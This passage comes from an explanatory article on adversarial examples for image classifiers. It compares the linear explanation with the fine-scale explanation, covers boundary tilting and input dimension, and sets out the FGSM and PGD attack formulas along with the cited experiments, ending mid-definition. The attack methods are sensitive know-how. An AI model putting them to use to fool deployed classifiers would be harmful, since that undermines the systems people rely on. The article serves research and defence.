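# The geometry of adversarial examples: linear structure and fine-scale structure in input space

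## What are adversarial examples, and what are the two explanations of them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs. Changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice can make a classifier that had recognised the object label it an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these inputs and produced them for every network they studied. The problem remains unsolved, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision.

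Researchers also disagree about the cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism". Two of the proposed explanations concern the shape of the function that a network computes. The first is that networks respond almost linearly over broad regions of input space, so many tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. The second is that small irregularities in the function also matter.

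### A classifier as a function on input space

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, called the input space. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for the ImageNet collection of photographs, is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

A classifier is a function on the input space. At each point it computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier geometrically, as dividing the input space into regions and giving each region a label. The decision boundary is the set of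 points where two classes tie for the highest score.

The margin of an input is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. It is positive when the classifier is correct and negative when it is wrong. An attack is a search for a nearby point with a negative margin.

Two norms are commonly used to measure how near a perturbed input is to the original. The maximum norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single input number. The Euclidean norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. For 32 by 32 images, the usual budget in the maximum norm is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

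With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an attack that changes all 3,072 numbers by the maximum allowed amount moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. This is small compared with the distance between two images of random noise, which is about 23.

Whether a change to an image fools a network depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, enough to make them hardly readable to a person, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

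### Gradients, attacks and transfer

Attackers find the bad directions with the input gradient. Every model is trained with a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The input gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per input number, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. Computing it takes about as much computation as running the model once more. Logits and margins have input gradients too.

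The simplest attack uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the input gradient. Each number in the input moves up or down by the full budget, whichever raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the iterated version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

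xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any point outside the budget back inside. After each step, PGD recomputes the gradient to choose the direction of the next one. Mądry and colleagues also restarted it from many random points within the budget.

If the gradient were the same everywhere within the budget, recomputing it at each step would not change PGD's direction, and with enough steps PGD would end at the same point FGSM reaches in one. A gap between their success rates is a rough sign of how much the gradient changes direction along PGD's path.

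Adversarial training turns attacks into a defence: the model learns from adversarial examples made against it as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum,

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and δ for the perturbation. The inner part is the attack, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make the worst case less bad. Goodfellow and colleagues had used FGSM for the inner part. On one network for handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained against one-step attacks later turned out to remain vulnerable to iterated ones.

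An attacker often has no access to the gradients of the model they want to fool. They can instead make the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they control, and try it on the target. If the target also gets it wrong, the example has transferred. In an early test, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of digit images. Perturbations made on one network and then enlarged somewhat fooled the other 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

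### Three scales of distance

Whether a network is "linear" depends on how far one moves. Most of the networks in this debate use ReLU units, which pass a number on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Such a network alternates between two operations,

N(x) = A_L ∘ φ ∘ A_(L−1) ∘ … ∘ φ ∘ A₁(x)

in the notation of *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024). Each A multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, and φ applies the ReLU to every number.

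If x moves so little that no unit switches on or off, each ReLU either passes its input along unchanged or replaces it with zero throughout the move. Both operations are linear, and so is any chain of them. The logits are therefore exactly linear in x, plus a constant, on that piece of input space, which is called a linear region. At the region's border, some unit switches on or off and the slope changes abruptly.

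These regions are small and very numerous (Zhang and Wu, 2020, *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*). *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) showed that in untrained networks with random weights, the number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the average distance to the nearest border shrinks in inverse proportion. A large network is exactly linear only over tiny distances.

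The same network cannot be close to linear over long distances. If its logits were linear everywhere, every point on the straight line between two images labelled "cat" would also get the label "cat", and real categories are not arranged that way. Linear classifiers do worse even on handwritten digits. The best one that Szegedy and colleagues trained got 7.4% of the test images wrong, while small networks with two hidden layers got about 1.6% wrong.

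Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, gave names to the distances involved. They considered inputs of Euclidean length √d, where d is the number of dimensions (for d = 3,072, √d is about 55), and in their networks an adversarial perturbation has a length of about 1. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, apply the names to trained networks as well:

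- The microscopic scale covers distances within one linear region, where no ReLU switches.
- The mesoscopic scale is the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial examples.
- The macroscopic scale covers distances between unrelated inputs.

Nobody disputes that a ReLU network is exactly linear at the microscopic scale and strongly non-linear at the macroscopic scale. The disagreement is about the scale in between, which is the only one that matters directly to an attack.

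Bubeck and colleagues use a strict test of linearity at that scale, which requires the input gradient to stay nearly constant. For every perturbation δ of mesoscopic size, the change ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖ must be small compared with ‖∇f(x)‖, where f is the network's output. "Local linearity" means this property, over a stated distance.

### The two explanations and what follows from each

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linear explanation. Designers choose nearly linear units because they make networks easy to train, but a linear function of thousands of inputs can change a lot when every input changes slightly in the right direction. This explanation doesn't require the function to be jagged.

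The fine-scale explanation began with Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples sit in scattered "pockets" of input space. In later, milder versions, a network has an overall slope around an image, but the function or its gradient also varies over distances much shorter than ε, and this variation partly determines where the nearest adversarial example lies and which attacks find it.

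Strictly speaking the two are compatible, since a function can climb steadily and have ripples on it. They do lead one to expect different things, though:

- If the linear explanation is right, the decision boundary near an image is close to flat, and beyond it lies a broad, connected region of error. Any perturbation that points far enough along the gradient ends up there. If fine-scale irregularity matters, the boundary is ragged. Regions of error can be narrow in some directions, and right and wrong answers may alternate along a line.
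- In a nearly linear network, FGSM should succeed almost as often as PGD, and the gradient at the starting point should forecast fairly well how much the loss will rise. In an irregular one that gradient is reliable only close by. FGSM then misses adversarial examples that PGD finds, and PGD's path bends.
- Models trained for the same task should learn similar overall slopes. The linear explanation therefore goes with high gradient alignment (the cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients at the same input) and with frequent transfer. Irregularities are more likely to be peculiar to one network. A perturbation that exploits the surrogate's own ripples wastes part of its budget on the target, and an attack that averages the ripples away should transfer better.

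None of these tests fully separates the two explanations. A broad region of error can have a ragged edge, and a one-step attack can fail because of one large, smooth bend with no ripples. The extreme form of the linear view is already ruled out, because iterated attacks succeed more often than one-step attacks on ordinary classifiers. Melamed and colleagues take this as showing that these classifiers are not entirely linear at the mesoscopic scale. How far they depart from linearity and how much that matters are still open questions.

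### Four meanings of "fine-scale"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "fine-scale", which covers at least four different things.

One kind of fine-scale structure is the kinks between linear regions. Every ReLU network has them, so their existence alone doesn't favour either explanation. It matters how much the slope changes at each kink. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and Wu found little change in the gradient between neighbouring regions. If so, near-linear behaviour can extend across many kinks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly note that a smooth function can approximate a ReLU network at scales slightly coarser than its regions.

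Another form of non-linearity is a gradient that varies rapidly. This can happen with or without kinks, and the function can still stay close to a straight line. For example, the slope of f(t) = t + 0.01 · sin(100t) oscillates between 0 and 2 with a period of about 0.063, so f is badly non-linear by the strict test. Yet f is never more than 0.01 from the line y = t. It therefore looks almost perfectly linear if you measure its values over a distance of 1, but highly non-linear if you measure its gradients. Both descriptions are correct, so it matters which of the two an experiment measured.

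Strong curvature can also occur near the data points, where attacks start. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient, or the direction of the decision boundary, changes with position. Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found it in networks trained against one-step attacks. The loss had a small, sharp bend around an image, and following the gradient from there produced a harmless perturbation, but a direction at right angles to the gradient, taken from another model, was still adversarial. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that this develops during training. FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD early on, but much less later. An attacker can often avoid the bend by taking a small random step before computing the gradient. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the random step strengthened the one-step attack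 even on models trained without adversarial examples, so ordinary networks may have some of this curvature too.

The last meaning is isolated pockets of error, which are small regions of wrong answers surrounded by right ones. It concerns the sign of the margin, while the other three concern slopes. Ripples of height 0.01 produce no pockets where the margin is 1. They can produce pockets only close to the decision boundary, where the margin is about as small as the ripples. Evidence that the gradient changes rapidly from point to point is therefore not by itself evidence of pockets.

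### Noise in the image and straight lines in input space

Adversarial perturbations of images usually look like fine-grained static, but we can't infer from this that they exploit fine-scale structure in the network. For example, a perturbation that alternately brightens and darkens neighbouring pixels, like a chessboard, is as fine-grained as a pattern can be. It is still a single vector in input space, and increasing its strength from zero moves the image along a straight line. The logits could change steadily or erratically along that line, and we can't tell which from how grainy the pattern looks.

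*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes image frequency from response frequency. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Response frequency is how quickly the network's output changes as the input changes. Fine-scale structure in input space concerns only response frequency.

How fine-grained a perturbation looks in the image doesn't determine how straight the network's response along it is. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along its noise-like FGSM direction and plotted all ten logits. The curves were visibly made of long straight pieces, and the network gave wrong answers over a wide range of ε, the size of the perturbation. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that the perturbations that fool convolutional networks get smaller and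 shift towards higher image frequencies during training. This result shows which directions become vulnerable, but not how straight the response along them is.

Conversely, a perturbation that looks smooth can produce an irregular response. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features, with random perturbations restricted to different bands of image frequency. The smoothest perturbations rose and fell only one to four times across the whole image. In every band, including the smoothest, the typical response differed from the linear prediction by more than 10% before the average pixel change reached half a brightness step on the 255-step scale. The usual limit on perturbations is eight steps.

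## Why can a linear function be fooled by a tiny change?

A linear function has no ripples, kinks or pockets, so if a linear classifier has adversarial examples, fine-scale irregularity cannot be their cause. Goodfellow and colleagues started with this case before turning to neural networks.

### The dot-product argument

A linear classifier for two classes computes the score

s(x) = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

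and picks the class from its sign. There are n inputs, each with its own weight, and b is a constant. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w · δ.

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. Input i can then contribute at most ε|wᵢ| to the change in the score, and it contributes exactly that when it moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The inputs do not compete for the budget, because the maximum norm limits each of them separately. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε · sign(w), and it raises the score by

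ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · m

where m is the mean absolute weight. The budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the change in the score grows with n.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the maximum norm because an ordinary digital image discards any difference in brightness smaller than one of its 255 steps. A sensible classifier's output should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. But the score of a linear classifier with many inputs can change a lot, because the small changes add up. They compared this to "accidental steganography", in which a signal too faint to see in any one pixel can dominate the score if it matches the weights.

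For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds exactly this optimum. If the correct label is y = +1 or y = −1, the classifier is right when y · s(x) is positive. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y · s(x))), whose gradient with respect to x is −y · w times a positive number. FGSM therefore moves each coordinate of x by ε in the direction that lowers y · s(x), for a total drop of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. No perturbation within the budget can lower y · s(x) further, so an iterated attack does no better.

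With three or more classes, FGSM is no longer exactly optimal, even if every logit is linear. Each wrong class has its own best direction, given by the difference between its weights and those of the correct class. An ideal attacker would pick the class that is easiest to reach. FGSM instead uses a sum of these differences, weighted by the probabilities the classifier gives the wrong classes.

### An example with 150,528 inputs

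A photograph of the usual ImageNet size contains 150,528 numbers. If a linear classifier for such photographs has weights that differ only in sign, and its weight vector w has a Euclidean length of 1, then each weight has size 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. We set ε to one brightness step, 1/255.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each number in the image goes up or down by one step. Each change moves the score up or down by about 0.00001, and most of these movements cancel. The sum of n random terms of equal size is typically √n times as large as one term. Here √n is about 388, so the score typically moves by 388 × 0.00001, or about 0.004.

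If every change instead has the same sign as its weight, none of the contributions cancel, and the score moves by 150,528 × 0.00001, or about 1.5. That is √n, or about 388, times as much as before. The two perturbations differ only in their signs, so they have the same maximum and Euclidean norms.

In general, the ratio is ‖w‖₁ divided by the Euclidean length of w. It is largest when the weights are equal, which is the best case for the attacker. It is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve, and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than all the others.

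This cancellation explains why random noise is a poor test of adversarial vulnerability and why training with it is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with random noise as large as the attack budget, ε. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% for a network trained with either ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and 90.4% for one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

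### From linear functions to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that neural networks, though nonlinear, are "too linear" to resist an attack designed for linear functions. The units designers favour are close to linear. A maxout unit, for example, outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even networks with S-shaped units usually work best when most units stay on the straight middle part of the curve.

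If this is right, FGSM should fool networks as well as linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs:

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (3s against 7s) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax regression (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
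| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The logistic regression had an error rate of only 1.6% on unaltered digits. The MNIST budget is a quarter of the range from black to white. A change that large is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed pixel values. For ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues showed one photograph that GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network, misclassified after a change of about one brightness step.

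An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples made to attack it. Averaging should have removed many of these errors if they came from quirks of the individual networks.

These results show that the gradient at the original image usually points towards a region of error, but not that the network is linear all the way there. A large perturbation can move an image across the decision boundary even if the gradient changes substantially along the way.

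The radial basis function (RBF) network in the last row of the table provides a contrast. It gives a class a high probability only near a stored centre μ, and the probability falls exponentially with the squared distance from μ, so the network cannot extrapolate as a linear function does. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the difference with images of random noise, counting an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network erred on 98.35% of these images, softmax regression on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none.

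However, the RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial examples. Its main advantage was low confidence in its wrong answers. The error rate is only a lower bound on the network's vulnerability, because FGSM need not be the best attack on a strongly curved function. RBF networks also generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with enough curvature to resist the attack, they could not get them to fit the training data well.

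### The ordinary signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the dot-product argument leaves out half of the comparison. The adversarial change w · δ grows with the number of inputs, but so does the ordinary signal w · x, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. What matters to an attacker is the ratio of the two. In the maximum norm, the distance from an image to a linear decision boundary is

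|s(x)| / ‖w‖₁

and if the top and bottom both grow in proportion to n, this distance does not change.

To test this, they trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), which are linear classifiers trained to keep the training examples at a safe distance from the boundary, to tell 3s from 7s. One SVM used the original digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and another used the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation, with a little noise added in both cases. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make 99% of the digits misclassified, the perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is a typical change of 0.16 per pixel in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones, almost the same even though the large images have 51 times as many dimensions.

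They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, and its left half is random noise. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained SVM had weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. The smallest change that reaches its boundary turns the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would also call that image halfway between the classes. A larger change in the same direction produces an image that belongs to the other class.

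High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. An attacker can use the dot-product argument to find the perturbation of a given size that changes the output most, but whether a small perturbation is enough to change the predicted class depends on the weights and the data.

Tanay and Griffin's last objection was that the textbook linear example doesn't look like the problem in deep networks. Fooling a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s takes a visible change, and the model's weights roughly resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that fools GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise.

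### Boundary tilting

An alternative explanation still allows a perfectly flat decision boundary. It assumes that natural images occupy only a small part of input space, near a low-dimensional set called the data manifold. A boundary can separate the classes well where it crosses the manifold but stay very close to the manifold as it extends beyond it. A short step off the manifold then crosses the boundary.

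In a follow-up article, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, reduced this to images with just two numbers, a and b. Suppose that b is always 0 in the natural images, that one class has a between −2 and −1, and that the other has a between 1 and 2. Now take the linear classifier with score

s = a · cos θ + b · sin θ

At θ = 0 the boundary is a vertical line midway between the classes, and increasing θ tilts it. As long as θ is below 90°, every natural image keeps its correct label, because b is 0 for these images and the score is therefore a positive multiple of a. But the distance from the image (1, 0) to the boundary is cos θ, which falls from 1 at θ = 0 to 0.5 at 60° and 0.017 at 89°.

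At 89°, a tiny change, almost entirely in b, can fool a classifier that makes no mistakes on natural images. This classifier has only two inputs, so strong vulnerability does not require high dimension.

The same relation holds in any number of dimensions. If i and j are the average images of two equally large classes, the average distance of the training images from a linear boundary, counting misclassified ones as negative, is

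½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two averages. The distance is largest for a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the closer average and has θ = 0.

Tilting the boundary reduces accuracy only slightly if the data vary little in the direction of the tilt. In one of the 2016 calculations, the data follow a bell curve whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the inputs.

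Tanay and Griffin proposed that standard learning methods tilt the boundary because of overfitting. If the training set contains a noisy point, the boundary can tilt to classify that point correctly and end up close to the rest of the data. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, counteracts this. When the weights are large, the SVM's loss comes almost entirely from misclassified points, so training adjusts the boundary to fit those few points. Keeping the weights small makes every training point contribute to the loss, so minimising it pushes the whole of each class away from the boundary.

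Their experiments on 3s and 7s fit this account. They trained SVMs with seven strengths of regularisation. θ was about 4° with the strongest and about 83° with the weakest, which by the formula above reduces the average distance to the boundary to roughly an eighth. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. As regularisation weakened further, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights began to look like noise. These overfitted classifiers were linear, but the perturbations that fooled them were faint and noise-like, much like those that fool GoogLeNet.

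Tanay and Griffin got the same result on the classification problem with black and white half-images once they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A regularised SVM tilted by only 3° and had very weak adversarial examples, while an unregularised SVM fitted every noisy image, tilted by 87° and had strong adversarial examples.

They produced an even more extreme case by rescaling the digits before training so that every direction in input space had equal variance. This gave enormous weight to directions that originally had almost no variance. The resulting SVM misclassified only 1.5% of ordinary test digits, but perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it.

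Boundary tilting is better seen as a correction to the linear explanation than as an alternative to it. In both, the decision boundary is flat and small changes add up along the weight vector. Tilting explains that the vulnerable linear functions are those with a lot of weight in directions where natural images barely vary. These weights increase ‖w‖₁, which helps the attacker, but add little to the score of a natural image.

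Overfitting is a less certain explanation for the adversarial examples of deep networks, and Tanay and Griffin offered it only as a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried penalising the absolute size of the first-layer weights in a maxout network. A penalty coefficient of 0.0025 kept training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients had no regularising benefit. In 2018 Tanay and Griffin had more success with a small convolutional network trained on digits. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step, lowered its test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and attacks then needed larger and more meaningful changes. They added that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear.

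### Does vulnerability grow with image size?

The two-dimensional example shows that a classifier can be vulnerable with only two inputs. Real networks may still become more vulnerable as the number of inputs grows.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argued that vulnerability does grow with input dimension, but more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested. The effect of an aligned perturbation, ε · n · m, grows in proportion to n only if the mean absolute weight m stays fixed. In practice, designers start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps signals from growing as they pass through the network. The effect then grows as n/√n = √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of untrained ReLU networks, then checked whether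 it still holds after training.

One experiment enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 to as much as 256 by 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size. But the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient, which corresponds to ‖w‖₁ in a linear function, grew in proportion to √n, where n is the number of input dimensions. Vulnerability grew with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence on n, and removed it at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

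This seems to contradict the SVM experiment, in which enlarging the images made no difference. The results probably differ because the classifiers treat redundant pixels differently. In an image enlarged eightfold in each direction, every original pixel has 64 copies. If a classifier divided the old weight evenly among them, its scores and ‖w‖₁ would stay the same, so it would be no easier to fool. The SVM's smooth weights were close to this solution.

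Random initial weights behave differently, because with 64 times as many inputs, each weight is only 8 times smaller. On a natural image, all 64 copies of a pixel have the same value, so their randomly signed contributions largely cancel, and their sum is about as large as the original pixel's contribution. An attacker can change each copy separately to prevent the cancellation, which makes the total effect 8 times as large. This is another case of tilting, because natural images do not vary at all along the differences between copies of the same pixel.

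Training does not necessarily remove such weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap grew as √n. They suggested that, away from the training data, a network's gradients tend to go back to behaving as they did at its random initialization.

Copying pixels adds inputs but no information, so the result might not carry over to real high-resolution photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger test in the opposite direction, which shrank high-resolution pictures to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels a side. The three tasks were to recognise 15 kinds of vegetable seed, recognise 30 kinds of food, and tell which of ten image generators had made a picture.

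For each task and resolution, they trained four architectures, each in an ordinary version and with three defences: adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and denoising of the input. This gave 192 networks. They attacked each network with small gradient steps until it gave a wrong answer, then recorded the mean squared change per pixel value. Their main measure was the smallest mean squared change that was enough to cause a wrong answer on 90% of the images.

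This figure fell as resolution rose. For the most robust network at each resolution, it was about 6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 on the food pictures, 15 times smaller on the seeds and over 20 times smaller on the generated images. The typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9 on the food pictures, and from just over 2 steps to less than half a step on the generated images.

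Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies the number of inputs by 39, and the three accounts predict different effects on the change needed per pixel. If margins stayed the same, the original argument with fixed weights would predict a 39-fold fall, and the √n rule a fall of about 6-fold. If the ordinary signal kept pace with the adversarial one, the change needed would not fall. For the most robust networks, the typical change per pixel fell by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.8, which is closest to the √n rule but somewhat smaller than it predicts. Undefended networks varied more. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, the factor was about 3 on food and 11 on the generated images, so no single power of n fits all of these results.

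The number of inputs may not be the only thing that matters in this experiment, since a larger picture also contains finer detail. One of the four architectures uses CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, and resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it. The encoder therefore had the same number of inputs at every resolution, but the undefended version still became easier to fool as resolution increased, with the required mean squared change falling 6.5-fold on food. The cause in this case must be the detail in the pictures or the number of pixels the attacker could change.

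### Why geometry alone may not explain it

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to high-dimensional space itself. Unlike the dot-product argument, which applies only to classifiers with a certain kind of weights, this argument applies to every possible classifier. It relies on concentration of measure, which means that in a cube with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to any region that fills at least half of the cube. So if a classifier gives a label to less than half of the cube, most points with that label are near a point with another label.

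Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examined a theorem of this kind by Shafahi and colleagues (2019). In the corrected form they give, an image is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest probability density of the image's class. The theorem is informative only if U is not too large, meaning that the images of a class are spread widely through the cube.

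To see whether real images meet this condition, the researchers fitted a box around each class and computed its volume. For the vegetable seeds, the average box filled roughly e^(−0.80n) of the cube at 32 by 32 pixels and e^(−2.91n) at 96 by 96. These volumes are so small that U becomes enormous and the theorem's lower bound falls below zero, where it gives no information. The volumes are rough estimates, since each class had at most a few thousand real pictures and the researchers added altered copies to reach 30,000. But the bound is so far below zero that moderate errors in the estimates would not make it positive.

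A robust classifier is possible in principle if the points within each class are tightly packed and the classes are far enough apart. Yet the trained networks became easier to fool as resolution rose, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is how the geometry interacts with the data or how the networks are designed.

### Experiments with a fixed number of inputs

Another way to isolate causes is to keep the image size constant and vary something else, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) did for several proposed causes in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*. They attacked their models with FGSM, a one-step method, so some apparent gains in robustness may only mean that the attack worked badly.

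To test the role of linearity, Li and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay. Networks with larger weights were clearly more confident on adversarial examples, but the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly and showed no consistent order. They concluded that linearity contributes to confident mistakes, but that this experiment could not establish it as a direct cause of the lost accuracy. The experiment is an imperfect test of linearity because weight decay makes the weights smaller, and a linear function with small weights is just as linear as one with large weights.

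They also suspected the softmax formula, which forces the probabilities to add up to 1, so a network that rules out the correct class must give its probability to some other class. Replacing softmax with a separate probability for each class lowered the confidence on adversarial examples. It also improved accuracy under weak attacks, but when ε was above about 0.1, accuracy fell further than with softmax.

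Replacing the final linear layer with one that compares the image's features to stored patterns by a bell-curve formula, much like an RBF network, gave a larger gain. Accuracy under strong attacks levelled off well above that of the ordinary networks, and confidence dropped as the attack grew stronger. This agrees with the contrast Goodfellow and colleagues found, but the evidence has the same weakness, because FGSM is least reliable on this kind of curved model.

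Other results fit better with boundary tilting. Li and colleagues trained ten small classifiers on CIFAR-10 and removed every training image that all ten always got wrong. A deeper network trained on the remaining images was more robust to attack and slightly less accurate on unaltered test images. We would expect this if hard or noisy training examples pull the decision boundary towards the rest of the data.

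Robustness also depended on how the classes were laid out. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on three sets of images, each with eleven classes and the same image size. In the first set, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so images from different classes could be closer together than images from the same class. The second set used ordinary ImageNet objects. In the third, every image was random noise within a narrow band of brightness, and each class had its own band. The network was least robust on the editing styles and most robust on the brightness bands. When Li and colleagues made the bands overlap, the network became less robust, although the image size had not changed.

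## Has it been proved that neural networks are nearly linear at the distance of an attack?

It has been proved only in part. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the linear explanation as a hypothesis. Since 2020, several groups have proved theorems about networks with random weights, and some of these theorems show that the network is nearly linear over the distance an attack needs. Proofs also exist for a few simplified kinds of trained network, but nobody has proved it for ordinary trained deep networks.

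### A random linear function

The theorems build on a calculation for a linear function f(x) = w · x, whose sign is the predicted class. We draw each of the d weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and fix an input x of Euclidean length √d, so that its entries have a typical size of 1.

The output f(x) is a sum of d independent terms wᵢxᵢ. Each term has variance xᵢ²/d, and these variances add up to ‖x‖²/d = 1, so f(x) is typically about 1 in size. The gradient is w itself. Its squared length is the sum of d squared weights, each with a mean of 1/d, so the gradient's length is also about 1. Moving against the gradient changes f by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, which puts the decision boundary at a distance of

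|f(x)| / ‖w‖ ≈ 1

while the input has length √d. The change needed is therefore only a fraction 1/√d of the input's length, which is about 2% for d = 3,072. For a photograph of the usual ImageNet size, the figure is about 0.3%.

The boundary is this close because of the cancellation described in the last section, which makes a random w almost perpendicular to any fixed x. The cosine of the angle between them is about 1/√d.

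A random function has not been trained on any task, so its outputs are neither right nor wrong. In these theorems, an adversarial example is therefore a nearby input where the output has the opposite sign.

### What a proof has to show

The same argument works for a curved function if the output at x is not too large, the gradient at x is not too short, and the gradient changes little over the distance the attack has to cover. Suppose f(x) = 1, the gradient at x has length 1, and within a distance of 2 from x the gradient never differs from its value at x by more than 1/4. Moving against the gradient at x then lowers f by at least 3/4 per unit of distance, so the sign of f flips within a distance of about 4/3.

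The third condition is the hard one to prove. It is the strict test of linearity from the first section, which Bubeck and colleagues wrote as a limit and Melamed and colleagues later turned into a formal definition. A network N is mesoscopically locally linear at an input x₀ of length at most √d if, for every v with ‖v‖ = o(√d),

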